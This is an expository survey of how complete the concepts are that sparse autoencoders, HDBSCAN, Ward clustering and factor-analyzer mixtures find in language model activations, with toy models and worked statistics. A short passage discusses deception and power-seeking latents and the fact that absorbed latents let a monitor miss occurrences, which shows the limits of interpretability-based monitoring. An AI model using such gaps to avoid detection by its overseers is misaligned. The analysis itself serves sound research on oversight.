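# How complete are the concepts that clustering and decomposition methods find in language models?

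## What it means for a list of a model's concepts to be complete

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. At each of its layers, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The models that Specht, Krey and colleagues compared in *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) have between 12 and 64 layers, and their activations have between 768 and 5,120 numbers each.

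A language model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Nobody assigns them meanings. They get their meanings through training, and researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, try to work out afterwards which properties they encode. Here, a concept is a property of the input or of the coming output that the model represents, such as "is a London borough" or "the next token will be a digit". A concept-discovery method produces a list of proposed concepts from the activations, without a predefined set of concepts to look for. It is hard to say how much of the model such a list covers, partly because "complete" has several meanings, and a list can be complete in one sense but have many gaps in another.

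### Grouping activations and taking them apart

Clustering methods take a large sample of activations, group those that lie close together, and treat each group as a candidate concept. Schwalbe's review of work on image models, *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), describes an early version called ACE, which grouped the activations of image patches and used the centre of each group as the concept's vector. Specht and colleagues do something similar for language models. For each layer separately, they compress 100,000 activations to 50 dimensions and run an algorithm that groups activations in dense regions and leaves the activations between them unassigned.

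Decomposition methods are based on the observation that one activation usually carries several properties at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which concerns tennis, two named players, an event in England and a lopsided result. A clustering method might group the headline with other tennis reports, while a decomposition writes its activation as a sum, with a separate part for each property.

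The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first turns the activation $x$ into $m$ non-negative numbers:

$$z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

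The weights $w_i$ and offset $c_i$ come from training, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. Each $i$ is a latent, one entry in the SAE's dictionary. (Much of the literature says "feature", for the entry and for the concept it supposedly stands for, which makes it easy to confuse the two.) A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction $d_i$ per latent, each scaled by $z_i$, plus a constant $b$:

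$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2\right]$$

The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, and the first term penalises its squared length. The second term penalises the use of latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, training could bring the second term close to zero without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match.

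The dictionary size, $m$, is the total number of latents, and the number of active latents is how many have $z_i > 0$ on a given token. Peng and colleagues compare dictionary size to the number of words in a language, and the number of active latents to the number of words it takes to describe one situation. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token. But dictionary size is a poor measure of how many concepts an SAE has found. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving around 12 million that did.

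### Five senses of "complete"

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer model. How much their latents explained was the question they were "least able to answer". They could pose it as a share of the model's performance, of its behaviour, or of its "true features", if a model has such things. Three years later, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) still had to argue for treating reconstruction, recovery of a known structure, and preserved behaviour separately. These three, together with what clustering methods measure and what can go wrong within a single entry, make five senses of completeness.

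A list of concepts can be complete in the sense that every activation belongs to at least one of them. Coverage measures this as the share of activations that a clustering method assigns to some cluster. The median coverage across the models and layers that Specht and colleagues clustered was 0.447. Low coverage means that much of the data fell outside the clusters. High coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the method found meaningful concepts, because some algorithms assign every point to a cluster by design. For example, a method that puts all activations in one cluster has perfect coverage but doesn't distinguish any concepts.

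The most common measure for an SAE is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance. Explained variance is averaged over tokens, so it mostly reflects properties that occur often or account for much of the activation vector's length.

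Completeness can also mean that the listed concepts preserve the model's output. To test this, one can replace the original activation with what the list retains of it, run the rest of the model, and compare the predictions. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2019) builds on this idea and defines a set of concepts as complete if the concept scores alone are enough to recover the model's prediction. Loss recovered, the usual metric for SAEs on language models, is a measure of the same kind.

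A complete list can also mean one that contains every concept the model has, which is probably the sense most readers have in mind. Recall is the share of a stated set of concepts that a method finds, so someone has to supply that set before recall can be measured.

Finally, a list may include a concept but miss some of its instances. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to Arabic script, and to little else when it is strongly active, but in their random examples it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. The same dictionary had three latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable characters. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a related failure, feature absorption,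 with the example of a latent for "starts with S". The pressure to use few latents favours having a more specific latent, such as one for the word "short", also represent the fact that the word starts with S. The general latent then does not fire on "short", even though its label covers that word.

### A model with ten concepts

A small invented model shows how much these can differ. It represents ten concepts, each along its own direction, with all ten directions at right angles to one another. Each concept is either present on a token, with length 1, or absent, independently of the others. Eight common concepts each occur on 10% of tokens, and two rare ones each occur on 0.36%, or about one token in 280.

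A concept that is present with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the activations. Each common concept contributes 0.09, so the eight together contribute 0.72. Each rare one contributes about 0.0036, so the two together contribute about 0.0072. A method that finds all eight common concepts and misses both rare ones explains 99% of the variance (0.72 out of 0.7272), but its recall is eight out of ten.

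Suppose also that the model's next word depends on the rare concepts whenever they are present, so that the reconstruction leads to the wrong word on every token with a rare concept and the right word on the other 99.3%. If a clustering method sorts tokens by which of the eight common concepts they have, it assigns every token to a group, including tokens whose rare concepts the grouping ignores.

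For the last sense, suppose one of the eight common concepts is affected by absorption. Its main latent fires on 70% of the tokens that carry the concept, and a ninth latent with the same direction fires on the other 30%. The other figures stay the same.

| Sense of "complete" | Quantity | Value in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation is assigned | Coverage | 100% |
| The variance is explained | Explained variance | 99% |
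| The output is preserved | Share of tokens with the right next word | 99.3% |
| Every concept is on the list | Recall | 80% |
| Each listed concept has its full range | Share of a concept's tokens on which its main latent fires | 70% for one concept |

A list can also have high recall and still fail to predict the model's output. Yeh and colleagues consider a model that takes the exclusive-or of its concepts, answering yes if an odd number of them are present and no otherwise. Suppose there are ten concepts, each present half the time. A list that lacks one of them has 90% recall and explains 90% of the variance, but predictions made from it are no more accurate than a coin toss. The effect of a missing concept depends on how the model uses it, which can't be determined from the concept's variance or frequency.

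The toy's rare concepts are also realistic. When Templeton and colleagues searched their dictionaries for chemical elements, they found latents for almost all the elements that appear often in text, but not for those that seldom appear. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of such concepts, with each further gain in explained performance requiring more latents than the last.

### Complete relative to what

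Even under a single definition of completeness, the figure depends on the set-up, starting with the choice of layer. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries cover one layer, halfway through the model. Templeton and colleagues believe that training spreads many features across several layers, in which case no single layer fully captures them. Clustering results also vary with depth. Specht and colleagues used the same settings at every layer and saw coverage fall from about 0.65 in early layers to about 0.4 in later ones.

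The corpus matters at least as much, since a method can only find concepts that the text activates in the model. Templeton and colleagues, for example, trained on text that contained none of the formatted dialogue that Anthropic finetunes Claude to handle. Peng and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that an SAE recovers the most common concepts in its training text first, and rarer ones only as the dictionary grows. They then trained SAEs on five different bodies of text, using activations from two embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector), and found that any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. That is much more overlap than they found with an older technique, principal component analysis, which mostly had none. Still, a large part of each list depends on the choice of text.

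Within a corpus, researchers still have to choose which token positions to sample. Specht and colleagues cut their sentences off at 128 tokens, so their sample misses anything a model represents only deep into a long document. They also require at least 50 members per cluster, so in a sample of 100,000 positions, a concept that appears at fewer than one in 2,000 cannot form its own cluster, however clearly the model represents it. The benchmark *MAxBench* (2026) instead uses the activation just before a word such as an animal's name, when the model is about to produce that word. According to its description of the data, a collection that includes every animal is unrealistic, and a method has to recover the whole concept from some of its instances.

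Whether a list is complete also depends on what counts as a concept. Schwalbe defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, with the task determining which ones are relevant. Peng and colleagues mean a single direction in a sparse sum. Specht and colleagues mean a concept manifold, a dense region that may be curved or have several dimensions. These definitions give different counts. The days of the week could be seven concepts or one concept with seven positions on it. A method that finds only Monday has a recall of one in seven if they are seven concepts, but its recall is less clear if they are one. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. Whether a dictionary with those two latents but none dedicated to New York City has missed it depends on whether combinations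 count.

### Why there is no answer key

The toy model's recall is easy to compute because its ten concepts were written down beforehand, but no such record exists for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise note that researchers can compare a learned dictionary with the one that generated the data when the data is synthetic, but have to validate each proposed feature some other way in a language model. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They also doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to frame the goal.

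A good fit to a model's activations is not enough to determine which latents are the right ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves, in a version of an old result from sparse coding, that two SAEs with the same dictionary and the same cap on active latents can both approximate the activations well and still activate different latents on the same input.

Peng and colleagues prove a more hopeful theorem from stronger premises. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few directions from one fixed dictionary, that the directions are separated well enough for the sum to determine its parts, and that inputs produce a rich enough variety of combinations. Under these assumptions the dictionary is essentially unique, in the sense that a rival that describes the activations exactly with fewer entries must, on some input, use at least twice as many of them at once.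 The two results are compatible because one concerns approximate fits and the other exact ones. Real SAEs are approximate, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that real models satisfy its premises. Their experiments lend the idea some support. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. This persistence is evidence about the concepts already on the list, but it leaves the true total unknown, and they expect that total to be very large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that no theorem yet establishes that the features researchers recover are unique and complete.

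### Claims of presence and claims of absence

For many purposes, the list doesn't need to be complete. A researcher who reports "we found a latent for X" needs evidence that this latent fires on X and on little else, and that changing it changes the output in the expected way. Undiscovered concepts elsewhere in the model don't weaken that evidence.

An incomplete list of concepts cannot show that a model has no feature for X, because that is a claim about every concept in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues could not find latents for many of them in their largest dictionary. It would have been wrong to conclude from the dictionary that the model lacked those boroughs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a search may fail because of the layer, the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty or the dataset.

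The difference matters most when people want to know whether a concept is absent. The same dictionaries contained latents related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. Finding them was informative, but it doesn't show that a model contains no representation of some dangerous plan. If someone can name the concept in advance, they don't need a complete list. As Schwalbe describes, they can collect labelled examples and train a simple classifier on the activations to see whether the information is there. Discovery methods are most useful for concepts that nobody thought to name, and for those, any assurance of absence depends on the list being complete.

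An absence claim can also be about a single message, as when someone infers that a message does not involve X because the latent for X is inactive on it. This inference requires the latent to capture X in full, but it does not require a complete list of concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against it because a concept that has split across several latents, or that a more specific latent has absorbed, can be present while the latent labeled with that concept is inactive. In the toy model, the dictionary explains 99% of the variance, but a monitor that watches the absorbed concept's main latent still misses three in ten occurrences.

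## Clustering activations and counting what falls outside the clusters

Coverage is calculated only from the activations that go into the clustering algorithm. A pipeline can lose concepts before clustering, when researchers choose which tokens to include, and again during clustering, when the algorithm drops groups that are too small or too sparse. How many concepts are lost, and whether coverage reflects the loss, depends on the pipeline.

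### Filtering before clustering: BERT in 2022

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered activations from BERT, an early 12-layer language model that Google trained to fill in hidden words. They used 250,000 sentences of news text, totaling about 5 million tokens. They treated each whole word as one token, averaging the activations of the pieces when BERT split a word.

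They clustered each layer separately with Ward's method. It starts with every token in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time until a chosen number, $K$, remains. At each step it picks the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between activations and their cluster centres. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, that increase is

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

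The method compares every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. Dalvi and colleagues put it at about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 activations, so 5 million tokens would take 625 times as much, or 250 terabytes. Other merging rules are possible, but each relies on its own assumptions about the structure of the space and the noise in the data. Dalvi and colleagues instead cut the data to about 210,000 tokens by discarding words that occur only once, words with a frequency above ten, and closed-class words (those from small fixed categories, such as "the", "of", "she" and "because").

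This filter removes whole classes of concept, however well the clustering works afterwards. It discards anything BERT represents only at closed-class words, such as whether "that" introduces a clause or points at something. Dropping words that occur only once can also hide a concept that is common but expressed by many rare words. Most misspellings, for example, are one-off strings, so the filter would discard most instances of "is misspelled" even if the model represented all of them in the same way.

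The treatment of frequent words is less clear. Under a literal reading of the description, a word with eleven occurrences in 5 million was dropped altogether, which would exclude most everyday vocabulary. But the clusters' labels include months of the year, so the filter may instead have capped the number of occurrences per word. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes a later version of the pipeline that does use a cap. It drops words with fewer than five occurrences, samples up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word, and forms 400 clusters. A cap excludes less, but it still removes many rare uses of common words. If 2% of a word's occurrences have some unusual sense, a random sample of ten has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

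Annotators gave a sample of the BERT clusters 174 distinct labels, of which 152 concern meaning and only 22 concern spelling, word form or grammar. Specht and colleagues, who did not filter out any words, used a language model to classify their clusters. It classified 45% of those in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 53% of those in Qwen3-8B as syntactic, a category that included word form and punctuation. Their examples include clusters for the definite article and the preposition "in", which the BERT filter would have removed. The filter may not explain the whole gap, because the models and labelling schemes also differ.

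The choice of $K$ loses more concepts. Dalvi and colleagues settled on 1,000 clusters by trial, after two standard statistics for choosing $K$ did not give reliable results. They wanted to avoid having many clusters of over 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words. With 210,000 tokens, the average cluster has 210 members. Ward's formula also favours absorbing small groups. Merging a group of five into a cluster of 500 increases the within-cluster sum of squares by about a fiftieth as much as merging two clusters of 500 the same distance apart. Ward's method can therefore merge a rare concept into a larger cluster without leaving any token unassigned.

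Ward's method assigns every token it is given to a cluster, so it covers all 210,000 tokens here, or about 4% of the original 5 million. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that finding a more varied set of concepts would require a way around the memory limit.

*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) turned the procedure into a general tool. One module extracts a model's activations and clusters them hierarchically. The other is a platform where people inspect each cluster as a word cloud with example sentences, helped by automatic labels. The labels come from the alignment method of *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), which matches clusters to traditional linguistic categories such as parts of speech. Alam and colleagues also applied the tool to models finetuned to detect sentiment and hate speech, and found clusters of negative and toxic words in the final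 layers. The platform makes it easier to judge the clusters that exist, but annotators never see the tokens that a filter removed.

### Explicit noise: UMAP and HDBSCAN

Specht and colleagues face a similar limit on computing power but handle it differently. They randomly sample 100,000 token positions from 5,000 Wikipedia sentences, without filtering by word type or frequency, and use the same positions at every layer. They scale each activation to length one, which discards anything the model encodes in the length alone. To reduce the activations to 50 dimensions, they use UMAP, which is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours (here, 30) and gives less weight to distances across the whole space.

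UMAP makes dense groups easier to find, but *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) warns that it can produce false structures and too many clusters when mishandled. Specht and colleagues check the reduction by comparing distances between 20,000 pairs of points before and after it. The error is 10 to 12 times the average original distance in early layers and 3 to 4 times in later ones. The comparison doesn't correct for scale, and UMAP can stretch the whole space, so a large error could mean that structure was lost or only that all the distances grew.

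The clustering itself uses HDBSCAN, which looks for regions where points are dense. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) lays out the steps. The algorithm first estimates how crowded each point's surroundings are, using the distance from the point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, $\mathrm{core}_k$. It then replaces the ordinary distance between two points with

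$$d_{\mathrm{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\mathrm{core}_k(a),\ \mathrm{core}_k(b),\ \lVert a-b\rVert\}$$

This pushes isolated points away from everything else, so they can't connect two dense groups. The algorithm links the points into a tree based on these distances and raises the density requirement step by step, which makes groups lose points and split. A split only counts if both parts reach the minimum cluster size. Otherwise, the smaller part drops out and the larger one stays the same cluster.

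The usual version keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities. Specht and colleagues instead keep the leaves of the tree, the groups that don't split further. This gives finer clusters but leaves points unassigned if they dropped out of a parent group before it split. They set both the minimum cluster size and $k$ (called "minimum samples" in the software) to 50.

The median coverage of 0.447 means that more than half of the activations typically belonged to no cluster. The same procedure covers about 0.2 of the activations of image models. Specht and colleagues also report a separation index, DBCV, which compares density within clusters to density between them on a scale from −1 to 1. Its median was 0.274 for language models and about 0.5 for image models. The language clusters therefore cover more of the activations but are less clearly separated.

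Both the index and coverage are higher in early layers than in later ones, with coverage falling from about 0.65 to about 0.4. Specht and colleagues attribute the fall in coverage to the richer structure of later layers, which is harder to capture. This is plausible, but the early-layer lists aren't necessarily more complete. In early layers, an activation depends heavily on its token, so a common token produces many near-identical activations. The paper's first-layer examples include clusters for commas, the equality sign and the word "in". A few hundred such clusters can cover a lot of text without representing much of the information the model encodes about it.

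The settings also cap the number of clusters at 2,000 per layer, because each cluster must contain at least 50 of the 100,000 activations. The actual numbers are much lower. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 9,398 labelled clusters over its 32 layers and Qwen3-8B has 11,496 over its 36, or roughly 300 per layer in each model. By comparison, the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million active latents. Latents and clusters aren't the same kind of unit, but a layer probably has far more than 300 concepts.

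The value of $k$, as well as the minimum cluster size, can prevent HDBSCAN from finding a rare concept. Suppose a concept occurs at one token in 5,000, so that the sample contains 20 instances, and the model represents them almost identically. They form a tight group, but even reducing the minimum cluster size to 10 may not help, because $k$ is still 50. Each instance has only 19 others nearby, so its 50th neighbour lies outside the group, and the algorithm treats the whole group as sparse. To find the concept at the original settings, the sample would need at least 250,000 positions. Specht and colleagues say that HDBSCAN's computational demands limit them to around 100,000.

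### What an unassigned activation may be

HDBSCAN labels the activations outside its clusters "noise", but most of the reasons an activation can end up there are compatible with it carrying a concept. The concept may be too rare to form a cluster, like the one above. The activation may lie between two clusters because it has properties of both, or in a sparse stretch of a concept manifold that leaf selection has divided into separate peaks. Or the concept may never form a dense region. If a model represents "is sarcastic" by adding the same small offset to activations about any subject, the activations for sarcastic sentences about football stay near those for other sentences about football, and no cluster for sarcasm appears.

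When the topics in a data set are already known, researchers can check what a clustering algorithm labels as noise. *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) applied UMAP and HDBSCAN to 288 speeches on 13 known topics. The algorithm found 11 clusters and left 41.7% of the speeches as noise. The paper describes the excluded speeches as procedural or low in signal, but the benchmark includes them under its 13 topics. The percentage doesn't transfer to the activations of a language model, because the data set is small and the embeddings represent whole speeches, but the result does show that a large noise group can consist of items with ordinary topics.

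Unassigned activations are therefore a good place to look for missing concepts. *CritLens* (2026), a tool for finding the criteria people use in product reviews, gives each noise point a novelty score based on how much it differs from the known clusters, on the theory that the most unusual points are the most likely to reveal a new criterion. The same ranking would work for activations, although it would favour concepts far from every cluster over those in the gaps between clusters. Searching the unassigned activations could still miss a concept like sarcasm in the example above, with or without the ranking, because many of its instances may already be in clusters for something else.

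### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, take a statistical approach that leaves nothing unassigned. A mixture of factor analyzers, or MFA, treats the activations as draws from $K$ overlapping regions, each with a centre and a few directions in which its members vary. An activation from region $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi)$$

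Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, $W_k$ contains its directions of variation, $z$ gives the activation's position along each of them, and $\epsilon$ is noise, independent in each dimension. Each region is thus a Gaussian distribution with covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$. In one region of Llama-3.1-8B, the centre corresponds to film and fiction genres in general, while individual directions separate fantasy from television series and from detective stories.

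Training adjusts all the regions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region had ten directions, and each MFA was trained on 100 million activations, a thousand times as many as the HDBSCAN pipeline can handle. Training on more activations helps find rare concepts, though the number of regions limits how many of them can have their own region.

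To assign an activation, the method computes a "responsibility" for each region, where $\pi_k$ is the region's overall weight in the mixture:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the responsibilities for an activation add up to one, however badly the regions fit it. Suppose the best region's term in the sum is $e^{-20}$, the runner-up's is $e^{-30}$, and the others are negligible. The best region's responsibility is then 99.995%. For an outlier with terms of $e^{-1000}$ and $e^{-1010}$, it is also 99.995%. The formula measures how much better one region fits than the others, but not whether any of them fits well. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may assign an activation from a rare or unfamiliar part of the space to the nearest region even if none describes it well.

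The poor fit does show up as reconstruction error. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean squared error fell from 1.098 with 1,000 regions to 0.800 with 32,000, a drop of 27%, while coverage was 100% throughout. An SAE at the same layer had an error of 0.592. (The paper says that SAEs reconstruct better in every setting, but its own figures show lower errors for all three MFAs at layer 8 of Llama and for the largest one at layer 18 of Gemma.)

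Shafran and colleagues also test whether the regions matter to the model's behaviour. In their localization experiments, a method has to find the part of an activation that carries a given variable, so that changing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. Three of the variables are facts about a place: its continent, its country and its language. The fourth is a pointer to a position among the options of a multiple-choice question. These are the accuracies for Gemma-2-2B, in per cent, with the supervised method DAS for comparison:

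| Variable | SAE | MFA | MFA, centres only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

The MFA beats the SAE on all four variables, and also does so on Llama-3.1-8B. The centres-only column is more important for judging completeness. Knowing an activation's region is enough to recover the facts about places, but not the answer position, which depends on variation within regions. A list with one concept per region would therefore omit a variable that the model demonstrably uses, even though every activation belongs to a region.

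These experiments provide little evidence about how complete the large MFAs are, because Shafran and colleagues trained separate, much smaller mixtures of 25 to 250 regions for localization. They trained these on the benchmark's own training examples, which may have given the mixtures an advantage over general-purpose SAEs. A single factor analyzer, with no division into regions, did just as well as the mixtures on the facts about places but reached only about 35% on answer position.

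The steering experiments do use the large MFAs. Shafran and colleagues took random samples of 250 regions, moved the model's activation part of the way towards a region's centre while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and had another model rate the text for fluency and how well it matched the region's description. On Gemma, the median score was about twice that of SAE latents. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than any of the unsupervised methods. These results are good evidence that many of the regions correspond to concepts the model has and can express, but the experiments don't test whether it has other concepts that no region represents.

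More regions did not consistently improve steering. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the extra regions may mostly divide broad concepts into smaller pieces. Of the 670 regions they compared with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. The number of regions is therefore a poor estimate of the number of concepts, and going from 8,000 to 32,000 regions doesn't mean that the method has found 24,000 new concepts.

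### Forced and optional assignment

Coverage of 100% is an empirical result only if the algorithm could have left something out. Ward's method, MFA and k-means can't leave anything out; k-means, for example, assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres. The BERTopic study rejected k-means partly because it often forced data points into clusters that didn't suit them. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which groups words by meaning, includes a baseline that gives every dictionary word its own cluster and so reaches full coverage without using any activations.

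Whether to assign every item to a cluster is a separate choice from how an algorithm forms the clusters. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses hierarchical clustering, as the BERT study does, but cuts the tree so that some items are left without a cluster, and doesn't merge them into the nearest one. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) runs HDBSCAN and then moves every noise point to the cluster with the nearest centre, which raises coverage to 100% without adding clusters.

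Dalvi and colleagues used both kinds of assignment in one study. After the forced clustering, they wanted more examples of the concepts that annotators had labelled. Assigning new tokens to the nearest cluster centre was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes, so they trained a classifier and accepted only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.97. They kept 997,195 tokens from 2 million further sentences, or roughly 2.5% of the tokens if those sentences were about as long as the first 250,000. Much of the rest presumably belonged to clusters that nobody had labelled or to words that the original filter excluded, so 2.5% is a more realistic indication of how much text the labelled concepts account for.

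Soft assignments can hide the same choice. Specht and colleagues give each activation a degree of membership in every cluster, and these degrees can add up to less than one, with the remainder representing noise or uncertainty. MFA responsibilities always add up to one, so they leave no remainder. Researchers could still leave activations unassigned by setting a minimum for an activation's overall probability density, which is the denominator of the responsibility formula. Coverage would then depend on both the quality of the fit and where they set the minimum.

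### How the settings move coverage

The effect of the settings is easiest to see in an invented sample where the right answer is known. It has 10,000 activations and four concepts:

- Month names account for 3,000 activations, with one dense peak of 1,100 for months in dates, another of 900 for months in running prose, and 1,000 activations spread thinly around and between them.
- Sports terms form a single dense group of 2,000.
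- Chemical elements form a tight group of 60.
- London boroughs form a tight group of 30.

The remaining 4,910 activations are scattered. Suppose HDBSCAN keeps the leaves of its tree, as in the pipeline above, and $k$ is small enough that even the boroughs count as dense.

| Setting | Clusters | Concepts found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size 25 | 5 | 4 | 40.9% |
| Minimum size 50 | 4 | 3 | 40.6% |
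| Minimum size 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 50.0% |
| Minimum size 1,000, noise moved to nearest cluster | 2 | 2 | 100% |

With a minimum cluster size of 25, the algorithm finds all four concepts but splits the months into two clusters and labels the 1,000 activations around the two peaks as noise. Raising the minimum to 50 loses the boroughs entirely but lowers coverage by only 0.3 points. At 1,000, the elements disappear as well, but coverage goes up because the smaller month peak is now too small to count as a cluster. The months therefore no longer split, and the activations around the peaks rejoin the group. Assigning each noise activation to its nearest cluster then doubles coverage without changing the list of concepts.

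In practice, a larger minimum cluster size can raise or lower coverage, depending on how many activations it loses in small groups and how many it regains by preventing splits. Two astronomy papers use UMAP and HDBSCAN to sort radio bursts. *Unsupervised Machine Learning Classification of FRB 20121102A across Distinct Active Episodes* (2026) reports that a larger minimum cluster size usually gives fewer clusters, and *Unveiling Hidden Clustering* (2026) reports that a larger $k$ generally leaves more points as noise.

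With a forced method, changing the number of clusters doesn't affect coverage unless researchers discard small clusters afterwards. If Ward's method divides the same 10,000 activations into ten clusters, each with at least 50 members, coverage is 100%. Cutting the same tree into 200 clusters might leave 120 with fewer than 50 members each, holding 3,000 activations in total. Discarding those 120 clusters reduces coverage to 70%, although the tree and the information in it haven't changed.

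Specht and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the same settings for every layer and model, so the drop in coverage with depth can't come from retuning. It could still come from settings that suit early layers better than late ones. Repeating the clustering with several minimum sizes and values of $k$ would show whether the drop persists. Comparing the resulting clusters would show which concepts appear or disappear as the settings change.

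## Handling clusters that no one can explain

After a method assigns activations to a cluster, someone still has to work out what they have in common, and sometimes nobody can. A cluster that still lacks an accepted explanation, called a residual cluster, raises coverage without adding a concept to the list.

### How common they were in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues randomly picked 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's final layer. They asked three annotators whether each cluster was meaningful, that is, whether its words shared some property of meaning, grammar or form. According to Alam and colleagues, the annotators could look up unfamiliar words on Google. After a round to settle disagreements, 243 clusters (87.1%) counted as meaningful and 36 (12.9%) did not.

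Since the sample was random, the result carries over to all 1,000 clusters, within a margin. With $\hat p = 36/279$, $n = 279$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, Wilson's formula for the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives 9.5% to 17.3%, or about 95 to 173 residual clusters in the whole layer. (Correcting for the fact that the sample was more than a quarter of the total narrows this to about 100 to 165.)

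The interval covers only sampling error, and the annotators' judgement adds further uncertainty. Their answers matched the final label 91.7% of the time, but about 79% would have matched by chance because most clusters were meaningful. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, is 0.61. Even this may be too high, because it compares each annotator with the consolidated label, which the annotators' own answers helped to determine. A typical annotator disagreed with that label on about 23 clusters, which is large compared with the total of 36 unexplained clusters.

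The 36 clusters may also mix those that seemed to have no common property with those that the annotators couldn't judge. Annotators could answer "don't know or can't judge", and their instructions recommended this for groups of words they couldn't understand at all, but the published results have only two categories.

### Unmatched and unexplained clusters

It takes less work to compare clusters with categories that linguists have already defined. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a category if at least 90% of its tokens had the same tag. Parts of speech matched the most clusters, 30% of the 1,000, followed by capitalization with 23%. WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, matched only 3.9%.

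70% of the clusters didn't match any part of speech, more than five times the share that annotators couldn't explain. Many failed to match for uninteresting reasons. One cluster contained several forms of verbs, so it fitted "verb" but none of the narrower tags. Merging the tags into nine broad ones raised the share of clusters that matched from 30% to 50%. Another cluster consisted of compound words, which are easy to recognize but weren't one of the categories. A match can also leave much unexplained. BERT had one cluster for decimal numbers in percentages and another for decimal numbers in sums of money, and both matched "cardinal number".

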